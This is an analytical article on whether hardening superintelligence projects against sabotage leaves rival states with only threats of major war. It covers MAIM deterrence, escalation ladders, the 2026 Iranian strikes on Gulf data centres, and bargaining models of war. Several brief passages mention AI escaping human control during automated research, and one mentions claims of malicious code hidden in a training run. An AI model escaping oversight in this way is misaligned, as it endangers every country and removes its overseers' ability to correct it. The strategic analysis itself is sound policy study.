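# When AI Projects Are Hardened Against Sabotage, Do Rivals Turn to Threats of Major War?

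## What is hardening, and which threats is it meant to defeat?

In debates about AI and national security, hardening means protecting an AI project against disruption by a hostile state. It can include better cybersecurity, stricter staff vetting, underground buildings, sites spread over several regions, air defences and spare capacity. The projects at issue aim to build superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists expect governments to try to stop a rival from building it first, by sabotage if they can and by open force if they cannot. Hardening is the obvious defence against sabotage, but its effect on the danger of open force is much harder to judge.

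### Why a rival might want to stop a project

A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control, as the Center for AI Safety put it in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* in March 2025. Rivals have reason for alarm in both cases, because a state that keeps control can threaten them, and an AI that escapes control endangers every country, including the one that built it.

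A state that keeps control of its AI is a worry because of how fast it could do research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reason that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons very quickly, among them missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. The ability to field each new weapon before others could counter the last would matter more than any single weapon. Such a state might even undermine nuclear deterrence. It would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even a nuclear-armed rival could not effectively resist. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure rivals. In their example, Russia would not be reassured by American promises.

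Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether any state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could grow very fast once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They think a loss of control is most likely during this process, because humans would supervise it only lightly. Even allies of the state that started it would have reason to worry.

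*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is more sceptical about how much a state would gain. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. This is a fair objection to the idea that dominance follows automatically, but it is less reassuring for a government that has to decide before it knows how well the conversion will work, and that may not get a second chance if it guesses wrong.

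Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis have argued that states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands need little prompting, since spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is their ordinary work. Burdette and Demelash examine in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether the development of AGI could tempt a state to go further and start a war, either to secure the advantages for itself or to deny them to others. A war to deny them to others is a preventive attack, which a state launches to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later.

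These questions have become more pressing. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress has clearly sped up on several measures of AI capability since 2024, though the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In August 2026, CNAS urged Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described this advice more bluntly than CNAS did.

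### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to build stability on these fears is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes a condition in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the underlying forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and forcibly prevent a rival from racing ahead, through cyberattacks on its data centres or strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

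The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. However, retaliation is central to MAD but not to MAIM, as Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Under MAIM, a state acts while its rival's project is still unfinished, before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM can work even when the victim never learns who sabotaged the project, because the risk of losing the work is enough to discourage the attempt.

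Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call such threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for total dominance as coercive and sabotage as self-defence. The two views are hard to reconcile, and in a crisis each government would presumably believe whichever suited it.

MAIM includes an escalation ladder, a list of hostile steps ordered from mild to severe. Each step leaves the other side a chance to back down.

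The lowest rung is espionage, in which a state finds out how far its rival has got and what the rival intends. Next comes covert sabotage, in which an intruder or insider degrades the project's work. The victim may take some time to notice, or may be unable to prove who did it. An overt cyberattack can do similar damage, and because it is done openly, it also serves as a message to the rival.

A limited strike is the next step up. It is an open military attack on a few AI facilities or the power plants that supply them. No government could pass this off as a malfunction, and people might die. A strike on American or Chinese projects would also hit a great power's own territory. Most data centres serving those two countries will lie inside their borders, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.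 The MAIM proposal recommends building data centres away from cities to keep a strike from spreading into a wider conflict.

The top rung is broader hostilities, meaning attacks on targets unrelated to AI. These could start small, but the most extreme form is major war, meaning a large-scale attack on a rival's homeland or any use of nuclear weapons against it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, gives several reasons for a state to escalate in steps rather than go straight to whatever works. Each step gives the other side a chance to stop. The attacker may not know whether a mild measure will be enough until it tries it. A state that has already taken small risks is also easier to believe when it threatens larger ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also see the early steps as a way to communicate when talks have failed to settle which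 activities a rival will not tolerate.

### Where denial turns into punishment

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment, and not every rung of the ladder works the same way. Denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, gives the ability to mount a successful defence as the standard case of denial, and sanctions or retaliatory air strikes as cases of punishment. The terms go back to the political scientist Glenn Snyder (*Deterrence and Defense*, 1961), and *Beyond deterrence* (2023) still cites him for the distinction.

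On the MAIM ladder, sabotage, cyberattack and limited strikes are mainly forms of denial, because they target the project itself. This is a slightly odd use of the word, which in military contexts usually means stopping an attack on oneself or an ally, not interfering with a rival's laboratory. But the logic is the same, since a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to fund it.

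MIRI places the boundary at broader hostilities. Destroying a data centre prevents it from training a model. If a rival destroys a port instead, the project can continue, so the attack stops it only if the government that owns the project decides that its ports are worth more.

The line between denial and punishment is sometimes blurred. A strike on a power plant may black out a town as well as a data centre, which makes it both. The proposal's supporters have also mixed the language of the two. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 TIME op-ed that set out MAIM for general readers, recommends that the United States warn that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", which is the language of punishment.

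MIRI, drawing on Michael Mazarr's work on deterrence, notes that many analysts consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment. But denial may not deter a determined state unless that state is almost certain to fail. MIRI doubts that sabotage can make failure that certain, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last sound version when something goes wrong. Sabotage would probably only delay them, and the prospect of delay may do little to deter a state that sees a chance at world dominance. If MIRI is right, a state that relies on MAIM is under some pressure to turn to punishment even before its rival hardens anything.

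### Kinds of hardening

Data-centre operators tend to use "hardening" narrowly. Bisnow, a property-news outlet, defines it as making the buildings physically more resilient and less vulnerable to attack. For a whole AI project, the term also covers people and computer networks, and each measure counters threats on a different part of the ladder.

| Kind of hardening | What it protects against |
|---|---|
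| Cybersecurity | Espionage, covert sabotage and open attack through computer networks |
| Vetting of staff | Insiders who steal secrets or damage the work for a foreign state |
| Barriers and blast-resistant building | Intruders, car bombs, smuggled explosives |
| Burial | Strikes from the air |
| Dispersal | The loss of any one site |
| Active defence | Drones, aircraft and missiles on their way to the target |
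| Spare capacity and backups | Lasting harm from an attack that gets through |

RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers, which give a rough measure of their cybersecurity. Only the highest levels are meant to hold against a capable state. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company had reached even the third level by July 2025, so none could be expected to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. RAND designed the scale around theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so it is only a proxy for resistance to sabotage. Still, an intruder who can copy a model unnoticed probably has enough access to do other harm.

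Good network security does little against insiders with authorized access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how foreign states recruit employees of American AI companies and use deceptive remote hiring to place their own people. A court convicted one former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including designs for custom hardware, for the benefit of China. Ordinary background checks may not catch someone backed by a capable intelligence service. The suggested remedies are closer vetting, like that used for government security clearances, and fewer people with access to sensitive systems.

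Owners have mostly designed physical protection for the threats they expected. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, lists fences, cameras, vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry, which are suited to terrorists and burglars. A security consultant told Jones that missiles had "not been the top priority". A few companies have begun to build data centres in underground bunkers, which costs roughly twice as much as building on the surface. Others argue for active defence. Gulf states already shield oil refineries and desalination plants from missiles, and could protect data centres in the same way.

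In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. Iran was punishing its enemies rather than trying to stop a superintelligence project, so the strikes are weak evidence of how a state would try to stop one. They do show that a common form of spare capacity can fail under attack. Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can carry the load. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and core services went down with them. Separate zones protect against accidents, which seldom hit two places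 on the same day, but an enemy can choose to hit several at once.

Copies in distant regions are a better safeguard, and for stored data they are also the cheapest, as the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones. An AI project that loses a building can recover a half-trained model from such a copy, but to finish training it the project must also replace the specialised chips it lost, which it can do quickly only if it has spares.

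### If the lower rungs stop working

Every measure in the table protects the project, but only active defence also protects the country around it, and then only partially. A government can bury a data centre but not its ports, power grid or cities. Thorough hardening would therefore remove a rival's means of denial but leave its means of punishment almost intact.

Once a project is hardened, the rival's next move depends on credibility, the degree to which the target believes that a threat would be carried out. MIRI divides credibility into capability and will. Hardening reduces a rival's capability for lesser attacks, such as hacking and sabotage, but a nuclear-armed rival would still be capable of major war. Its will to start one over an AI project is less certain, given how the other side could retaliate.

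Hendrycks and Khoja expect that some states would escalate if measures short of major war stopped working. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. They also think other states would read heavy hardening as proof of hostile intent, which is one reason they want states to limit it. Alternatively, a government left with only the threat of a ruinous war might see that nobody believed the threat and stop making it. Both possibilities assume a project that can withstand everything short of major war, but the Gulf data centres of March 2026 could not withstand drones.

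## Does hardening leave only threats of major war?

A rival runs out of threats short of major war only when a project can withstand cyberattacks, disloyal staff and limited strikes. No known AI project could do that in late 2026, and strategists disagree about whether one ever will. Governments can also put pressure on each other without attacking data centres, and hardening does little to protect against that pressure.

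### Which protection closes which rung

A company with excellent network security and carefully vetted staff could still lose its largest data centre to a missile. Burying the data centre would protect it from most missiles, but not from an intruder on the network or an employee paid by a foreign government. It would also still depend on power lines and cooling equipment at the surface.

The effect of dispersal is harder to judge. If a project spreads its work over many sites, no single strike can stop it. But the sites have to exchange a lot of data, and if they all run the same software, one flaw could affect every one of them. More sites also need more staff, which means more vetting.

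| Protection in place | What a rival could still try, short of major war |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity alone | Recruiting insiders, physical sabotage, limited strikes |
| Cybersecurity and vetting of staff | Physical sabotage by outsiders, limited strikes |
| Burial alone | Cyberattack, recruiting insiders, attacks on outside power and cooling |
| Dispersal alone | Cyberattack, recruiting insiders, strikes on several sites at once |
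| All of these, plus active defence, a protected power supply and spare chips | Export controls, sanctions and other outside pressure |

Even the last row slightly overstates the defender's security. Delaney lists measures that China might take against American AI, including assassinating leading researchers, who can't stay inside hardened facilities all the time. Another measure would take less effort and be harder to rule out. China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American training run, whether or not it had. If the Americans couldn't disprove the claim, they might hesitate to use the resulting model for military work, which is where most of the strategic advantage would come from.

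### Is full hardening practical?

The original MAIM proposal depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that they will. They estimate that a hardened data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars. AI chips give off so much heat that cooling them underground would be difficult, and existing buildings would be hard to convert. Hackers and insiders might still get into a hardened data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardening would compete with research for money and time, so a state that hardened its project could fall behind in the AI race.

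The objection that hardening costs too much is weaker than it once was. Amazon alone committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Hardening that cost several hundred billion dollars would still be expensive, but it would cost less than the industry spends in a year. A government also would not have to protect everything. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the most advanced models, so a state could harden only the part that its leading project needs.

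Time is a more serious obstacle, because data centres are growing fast. The largest in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the 800 or so that the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

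If an ordinary site takes a year to build, a hardened one would take at least two years longer. If the trend held, the power record would grow about fivefold in those two years, and a bunker designed to match today's largest site would be fairly small by the time it opened. The record for computing power has grown even faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI, or about elevenfold over two years. The bunker's owner could make up some of the shortfall in computing power by waiting to install the newest chips, but could not easily add more power and cooling to a finished cavern.

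This delay matters less if the government keeps its surface sites running while it digs. It could train its models in ordinary buildings and move the work underground when it began to expect an attack. That would be expensive, and the project would be exposed until the move, but the state could keep competing during the years of construction. A country that can afford to build twice therefore faces a less stark choice between speed and safety than MAIM's proponents suggest.

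A government cannot secure a project's networks by reinforcing its buildings. AI companies scored poorly on RAND's security scale in mid-2025, and progress since then is hard to measure. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still recommends that government agencies write consensus guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. If those guidelines have not been written yet, few projects are likely to have the protections they would require.

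AI is changing both cyber attack and defense, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways it may do so, some of which help attackers and some defenders. Defenders start with several advantages, because they design the network the attacker has to cross, they can watch what happens on it, and an attack takes time. AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so the paper does not name an overall winner. But a secret government project could probably use these defensive advantages better than a company with millions of customers, because it could do without most connections to the outside world.

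### Sabotage may only cause delay

If sabotage only delays a project, as MIRI argues, rivals may gradually turn to threats of punishment even if no project is hardened. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, expects attacks on hardware to fall short as well, because they rarely reach all of it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. An AI project's chips may be of several types and housed in buildings run by several organisations, and staff who notice an attack can switch off the power.

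Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments in a crisis. The American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though the sample was small and players do not face real losses.

A rival that wants to stop the project for good would therefore have to threaten something worse than delay. But a rival that is a few months behind may only want to keep up, and repeated delays of a few months could be enough for that. Delaney counts a six-month delay as a success for the attacker. Leaders also differ in how much risk they accept, and Abecassis concedes that cautious ones might abandon a project that would probably fail, even if the potential gain seemed to justify the risk. Hendrycks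 and Khoja make a more modest case for sabotage, arguing that the threat of it is useful if it steers a determined state away from the most dangerous methods, such as handing all AI research over to AI.

If Abecassis is right, hardening also takes less away from rivals than it appears to, because the sabotage it prevents would not have stopped the project anyway. A rival that understood this would already be considering harsher threats, so hardening would speed up a change that had other causes.

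### Too many targets for a limited strike?

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, may not have a limited strike available as an option between sabotage and war. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, the size of their AI industries, rather than any protection they have built, already rules out a limited strike.

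The number of targets an attacker would need to hit depends on its aim. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. The rest is presumably spread across many smaller buildings, so destroying a great power's whole AI industry could easily take hundreds of strikes. Stopping one project would take fewer. When Epoch AI introduced the database, 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. A single company trains its best models at only a few sites, so an attacker who knew which ones could do a lot of damage by hitting only those.

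But the damage might not last. Since most AI computing power serves other purposes, a government that lost its main training site could take over commercial data centres and start again from a backup. This would be slow and unpopular, and the commercial hardware might not suit the work, but the project would survive. A strike on a few sites is therefore more likely to interrupt a great power's AI programme than to end it, although a smaller country with one large campus has no such reserve of computing power.

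#### The Gulf strikes of 2026

The Iranian drone attacks of March 2026 are the best available evidence of what a limited strike does to a data centre. Tom's Hardware reported that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called them the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

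Six months later, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. A few drones had put buildings out of use for at least half a year, but Amazon said most customers had long since resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

An AI project would be harder to move than a bank or a delivery company. It needs a very large number of scarce, specialised chips in one place or in closely connected places. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realise how little computing capacity is available. Even with good backups, a project might wait months for somewhere to resume training.

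The attacks are weaker evidence of how China or the United States would behave. Iran was already at war when it launched them, so it did not have to worry about starting one. It hit buildings at short range, in neighbouring countries rather than on American soil. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military. The attacks therefore do not show that a great power could strike a data centre in Indiana and keep the conflict small.

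Iran's threat against a second target is closer to the kind described in the MAIM proposal. In April 2026 its armed forces released a video warning that they might attack Stargate UAE, an unfinished AI data centre outside Abu Dhabi. The video included a map purportedly showing the site's location, near an air base that hosts American troops. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus and will cost about $30 billion.

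The Emirates responded by changing the design. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), officials will probably keep building the first phase with extra protection and spread the rest of the campus across the country. They are considering underground halls, and perhaps sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The new design also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. These details come from anonymous sources, the plan is not final, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going ahead as planned. Still, an open threat against an AI site seems to have led to hardening instead of restraint. That is not encouraging for MAIM, though it is only a partial test because Iran was not demanding that the Emirates give up advanced AI.

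Many analysts now favour this kind of protection outside the Gulf too. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to disperse data centres and to stop treating their defence as only a cybersecurity problem. Mazarr recommends concealing, dispersing and hardening American AI infrastructure so that no rival could expect to disable it in a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and ranks this above winning the race. Governments that take this advice will make limited strikes less useful, even if none of them achieves complete protection.

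### Pressure that goes around the defences

Putting an AI project in a bunker does not protect the factories that supply it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. States already apply this kind of pressure through export controls, which Abecassis names as the only measure governments have openly taken against rivals' AI progress. Abecassis would prefer to set red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research.

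The Emirati campus shows how much influence a supplier can have. To get Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. Washington changed the course of a major AI programme without threatening force. But the Emirates were a friendly country that could not make the chips itself, and a rival great power would give up less.

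Export controls also work slowly, because they block new chips but don't affect those already installed. If the record for computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a project that matched the record until its supplies stopped would have about a third of the record-holder's computing power a year later. That would seriously set back a project with years of work ahead, but one that expected to finish in three months could ignore the controls. A project with a stockpile of chips could hold out for longer.

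The United States also has more ways to apply this pressure than China does, because it and its allies control much of the chip supply chain. IFP still sees gaps in the American controls and thinks Washington should close them. China's most direct way to deny chips to American companies would be to blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, but a blockade could itself start a major war.

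Sanctions are easier to impose but probably less effective. A government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant has little reason to worry about several years of lost trade. Sanctions could matter more to a government that doubts whether superintelligence is near, or to a smaller country that hosts data centres for someone else.

Attacks on the power supply are faster, but they are hard to keep limited if the project shares a public grid with homes and hospitals. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. An attacker might intend a blackout as a step short of war, but the other side might see it as the start of one. A project can reduce this danger with its own power stations, and the Emirates are likely to add backup power and cooling to their campus.

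A rival willing to use nuclear weapons would have one more way to disable a hardened project. A nuclear explosion high above a country would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage power grids and electronic circuits over a wide area. Delaney thinks a small number of such explosions could set American AI back by years, and doubts that the United States could intercept every missile. Such an attack would be major war by any reasonable definition, but it would be meant to stop the project from functioning. So even a state with only nuclear threats left would not have to rely entirely on threats of punishment.

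### Which projects fit the premise

The leading American companies have not yet hardened their AI projects against sabotage. They train their models in huge buildings above ground, and their security is probably too weak to keep out a capable state. A rival would still have many ways to slow them down short of war. The Emirati campus will be better protected against drones once the new plan is complete, but it will depend on imported chips as long as it operates.

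A secret government project would come closest to leaving rivals with only threats of major war, if it had its own power supply, a small and carefully vetted staff, isolated networks and enough stored chips to finish its work. Building one would take years, and rivals might notice. Once it was built, their other forms of pressure would all work slowly, so the value of those would depend on how much time was left.

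Estimates of how long that would be vary. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time between fully automated AI research and superintelligence at months to years, while Abecassis cites others who think the process could be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to. Export controls could make a difference over several years but not over several weeks. If the process took only weeks, a rival that had failed to act earlier would have to choose between accepting the result and threatening major war.

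The United States or China could leave the other with only threats of major war without building any bunkers. If Mazarr is right that neither can stop the other's AI industry with conventional strikes, then cyberattacks and insiders are the main practical means of sabotage, and good cybersecurity and vetting would remove them. These measures are cheaper and quicker than building bunkers, and companies already have reason to want them because they also prevent theft. A government could therefore put its rival in this position while believing that it was only protecting its secrets.

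## How does losing the option of sabotage change a rival's choice?

Once hardening has made sabotage almost useless, a rival can either go to war over the project or leave it alone. A simple calculation helps show which it would choose, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

### A simple model of the choice

Let V be how much the rival values stopping the project, and let C be the rival's expected loss from acting. C includes whatever the rival expects to suffer for acting, such as retaliation, whether or not the action works. An action that succeeds with probability p is then worth pV − C, and doing nothing is worth 0.

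Suppose V is 100. Sabotage has a 0.5 chance of working and the rival loses 5 by trying it, so it is worth 45. Major war has a 0.8 chance of stopping the project, but the rival loses 60 by fighting it, so war is worth only 20 and the rival chooses sabotage.

The owner then hardens the project. Sabotage now works only one time in twenty and is worth nothing to the rival. War also becomes a little less likely to work, with a probability of 0.7, and its value falls to 10. War is a worse option than before, but the rival now chooses it because sabotage, which it preferred, is no longer worthwhile.

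| Option | Value before hardening | Value after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, at a cost of 5 | 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 | 0.05 × 100 − 5 = 0 |
| Major war, at a cost of 60 | 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20 | 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10 |
| Major war, at a cost of 90 | 0.8 × 100 − 90 = −10 | 0.7 × 100 − 90 = −20 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

After hardening, the rival attacks if its losses from war would be less than 70 and does nothing if they would be greater. Its losses in a war against a nuclear-armed state could be many times 70, provided the rival believes the other side would retaliate.

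The outcome also depends on V. If war costs 60, rivals fall into four groups:

| Value the rival puts on stopping the project | Choice before hardening | Choice after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 to about 86 | Sabotage | Nothing |
| About 86 to about 183 | Sabotage | War |
| Above about 183 | War | War |

Hardening therefore works well against a rival that is only moderately worried, but it is dangerous against one that would rather use sabotage and is worried enough to fight if it can't.

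### When the defender has to guess

The project's owner doesn't know what V is. Suppose the rival would lose 90 from a war. Once the project is hardened, a rival with V = 100 does nothing, but one with V = 150 attacks, because its net gain from war is 0.7 × 150 − 90 = 15. If the owner thinks there is a 20% chance of facing the second kind, hardening raises the chance of war from zero to 20%, since both kinds would have chosen sabotage before.

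A government might accept that risk knowingly. Without hardening, its project has a 50% chance of surviving sabotage. With hardening, there is an 80% chance that the rival leaves the project alone and a 20% chance of a war that the project has a 30% chance of surviving. Hardening therefore raises the project's overall chance of survival by 36 percentage points, to 86%, but brings a 20% risk of war. Ignoring the cost of hardening, this is worthwhile only if the government considers the other damage from a war less than 1.8 times as bad as losing the project.

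### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

War destroys things both sides value, so they should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon examined why they sometimes can't in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two main explanations to superintelligence.

One is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than the other side does, and has reasons to exaggerate them. AI makes this worse because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting models are. Spies inside the project would help reveal this. Delaney thinks more openness would probably reduce the risk of war, but that it could backfire if a government learned something alarming.

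The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Delaney considers this the more serious of the two for AI. It often arises when one country is gaining power relative to another.

Two countries share a prize worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. The declining country has a 0.8 probability of winning a war this year, but only 0.1 next year. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting costs each side 10. War this year is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining country and 30 to the rising one. A deal that gave the declining country 160 and the rising one 40 would be better for both.

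Next year, the rising country could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it would not settle for less. That leaves the declining country at most 20. Even if the rising country gave up the whole 100 this year, the declining country would end up with at most 120, less than the 150 it can expect from fighting now. It therefore attacks, although both countries could see a better outcome.

The political scientist Robert Powell developed this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A large, rapid shift in power is dangerous because the rising state can concede only so much now and can't commit itself to being generous once it is stronger.

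Superintelligence could be an extreme case, because a government with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier promise and other countries could not punish it. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage. Other countries might be content with a share of the wealth if they could trust the builder to leave them alone. Delaney suggests that better lie detection, or an AI that refused to help its own government disempower other countries, might make such a promise believable, but rivals can't rely on either today.

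### How sabotage can prevent a war

If a rapid shift in power creates a risk of war, slowing the shift may reduce that risk. Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, calls low-level attacks that do this "hassling". Sabotage and limited strikes would both count. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) challenges the common view that such attacks are destabilising and argues that they can avert a preventive war.

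In the example of the two countries, suppose the declining country uses sabotage to cut the rising country's chance of winning a war next year from 0.9 to 0.5. The rising country can then expect only 40 from that war, which leaves up to 60 for the declining country. With the 100 it gets this year, the declining country can get as much as 160, or 155 if the sabotage costs 5. That is slightly more than the 150 it would expect from war this year. The rising country gets 40, which is better than the 30 it would expect from war this year, so both can accept the deal.

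The sabotage in this example only slowed the rising country down, which is all that MIRI expects sabotage to do. Delay can therefore be enough to prevent a war if it keeps the shift in power small. However, the example ends after two years, while a real rival would have to keep causing delays for as long as the project continued. If the project's owner hardens it at any point, the rising country's chance goes back to 0.9 and the deal fails.

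Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, offers a different explanation. Low-level conflict wastes resources that the winner of a war would otherwise gain, which makes war less tempting. On this account, sabotage might help keep the peace even if it hardly slowed the project. The explanation seems to fit AI less well, because a frightened rival would fight mainly to remove a danger, and a poorer enemy with the same project would be just as dangerous.

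### When better sabotage makes war more likely

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) shows that improving states' ability to carry out sabotage does not always make everyone safer.

In this model, a rising state first decides how much to invest in its future strength. Its rival sees the investment and can accept it, reduce it by hassling, or go to war. The rising state has only a rough idea of how good its rival is at hassling. The rival might have a secret cyberweapon, for example, or be unusually willing to use the weapons it has. A rival that is good at hassling will put up with a larger investment before going to war, because it can reduce the investment with less harm to itself than a war would cause.

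Schram works through a case in which there is an 80% chance that the rival is good at hassling and a 20% chance that it is less good. The less able rival goes to war if the rising state invests more than 0.625, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1. The more able rival goes to war only above 0.675. The rising state could invest up to 0.675, but it would then run a 20% risk of war. The small extra investment isn't worth that risk, so it stops at 0.625.

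Then the rival becomes visibly better at hassling, whether it is the more able or the less able kind. The limits rise to 0.65 and 0.825, and the gap between them is now large enough that the rising state prefers to gamble. It invests 0.825, and the risk of war rises from zero to 20%. Schram calls this emboldening. The rising state's expected payoff falls from about 0.40 to 0.24 because it now faces more effective hassling and a risk of war. The more able rival's payoff also falls, from 0.45 to 0.40, and the less able rival gains nothing.

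Better hassling can also backfire without causing a war, by making the rival more predictable. When the rising state is unsure what its rival will tolerate, it has to invest less. If a visible improvement in hassling makes the two kinds of rival behave more alike, the rising state can invest closer to the most its rival will tolerate. In Schram's example, investment rises from 0.625 to 0.7. Schram proves that emboldening and predictability are the only ways better hassling can leave the rival worse off in this model.

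Schram offers the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a case of emboldening. The United States had bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in 1998, after Iraq turned weapons inspectors away. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. An Iraqi adviser had predicted that the Americans would use air power instead of sending troops. If the United States had been worse at limited strikes, Saddam might have expected an invasion and let the inspectors in. This is plausible, but Saddam's main explanation for resisting inspections was that they would expose Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. Schram acknowledges that nobody can know what Saddam would have done otherwise.

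#### Applying the model to hardening

Hardening makes a rival worse at sabotage, so it can reverse these effects. In the emboldening example, if hardening returned the rival to its old abilities, the risk of war would fall from 20% to zero.

In Schram's formula, the largest investment that either kind of rival will tolerate falls towards 0.5 as the project becomes almost impossible to sabotage. The rising state invests no more than that, so there is no war. It also ends up stronger than in the original example, despite investing less, because its rival no longer destroys part of what it builds.

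This result is much more encouraging than the simple model's, in which hardening led to war. One reason is that Schram's rising state can choose a smaller project, whereas the owner in the simple model never scales back. Schram's rising state also knows how much a war would harm its rival, so it knows when to stop. A real government would have to guess, so the gamble Schram describes could return in a different form.

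In principle, a state could scale back a superintelligence project. Delaney argues that no single threshold separates safety from domination, and that the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities matters instead. A state could therefore harden its project and then slow down to keep its lead small. But a state that hardened its project to win the race probably wouldn't want to slow down.

### How much would a rival care?

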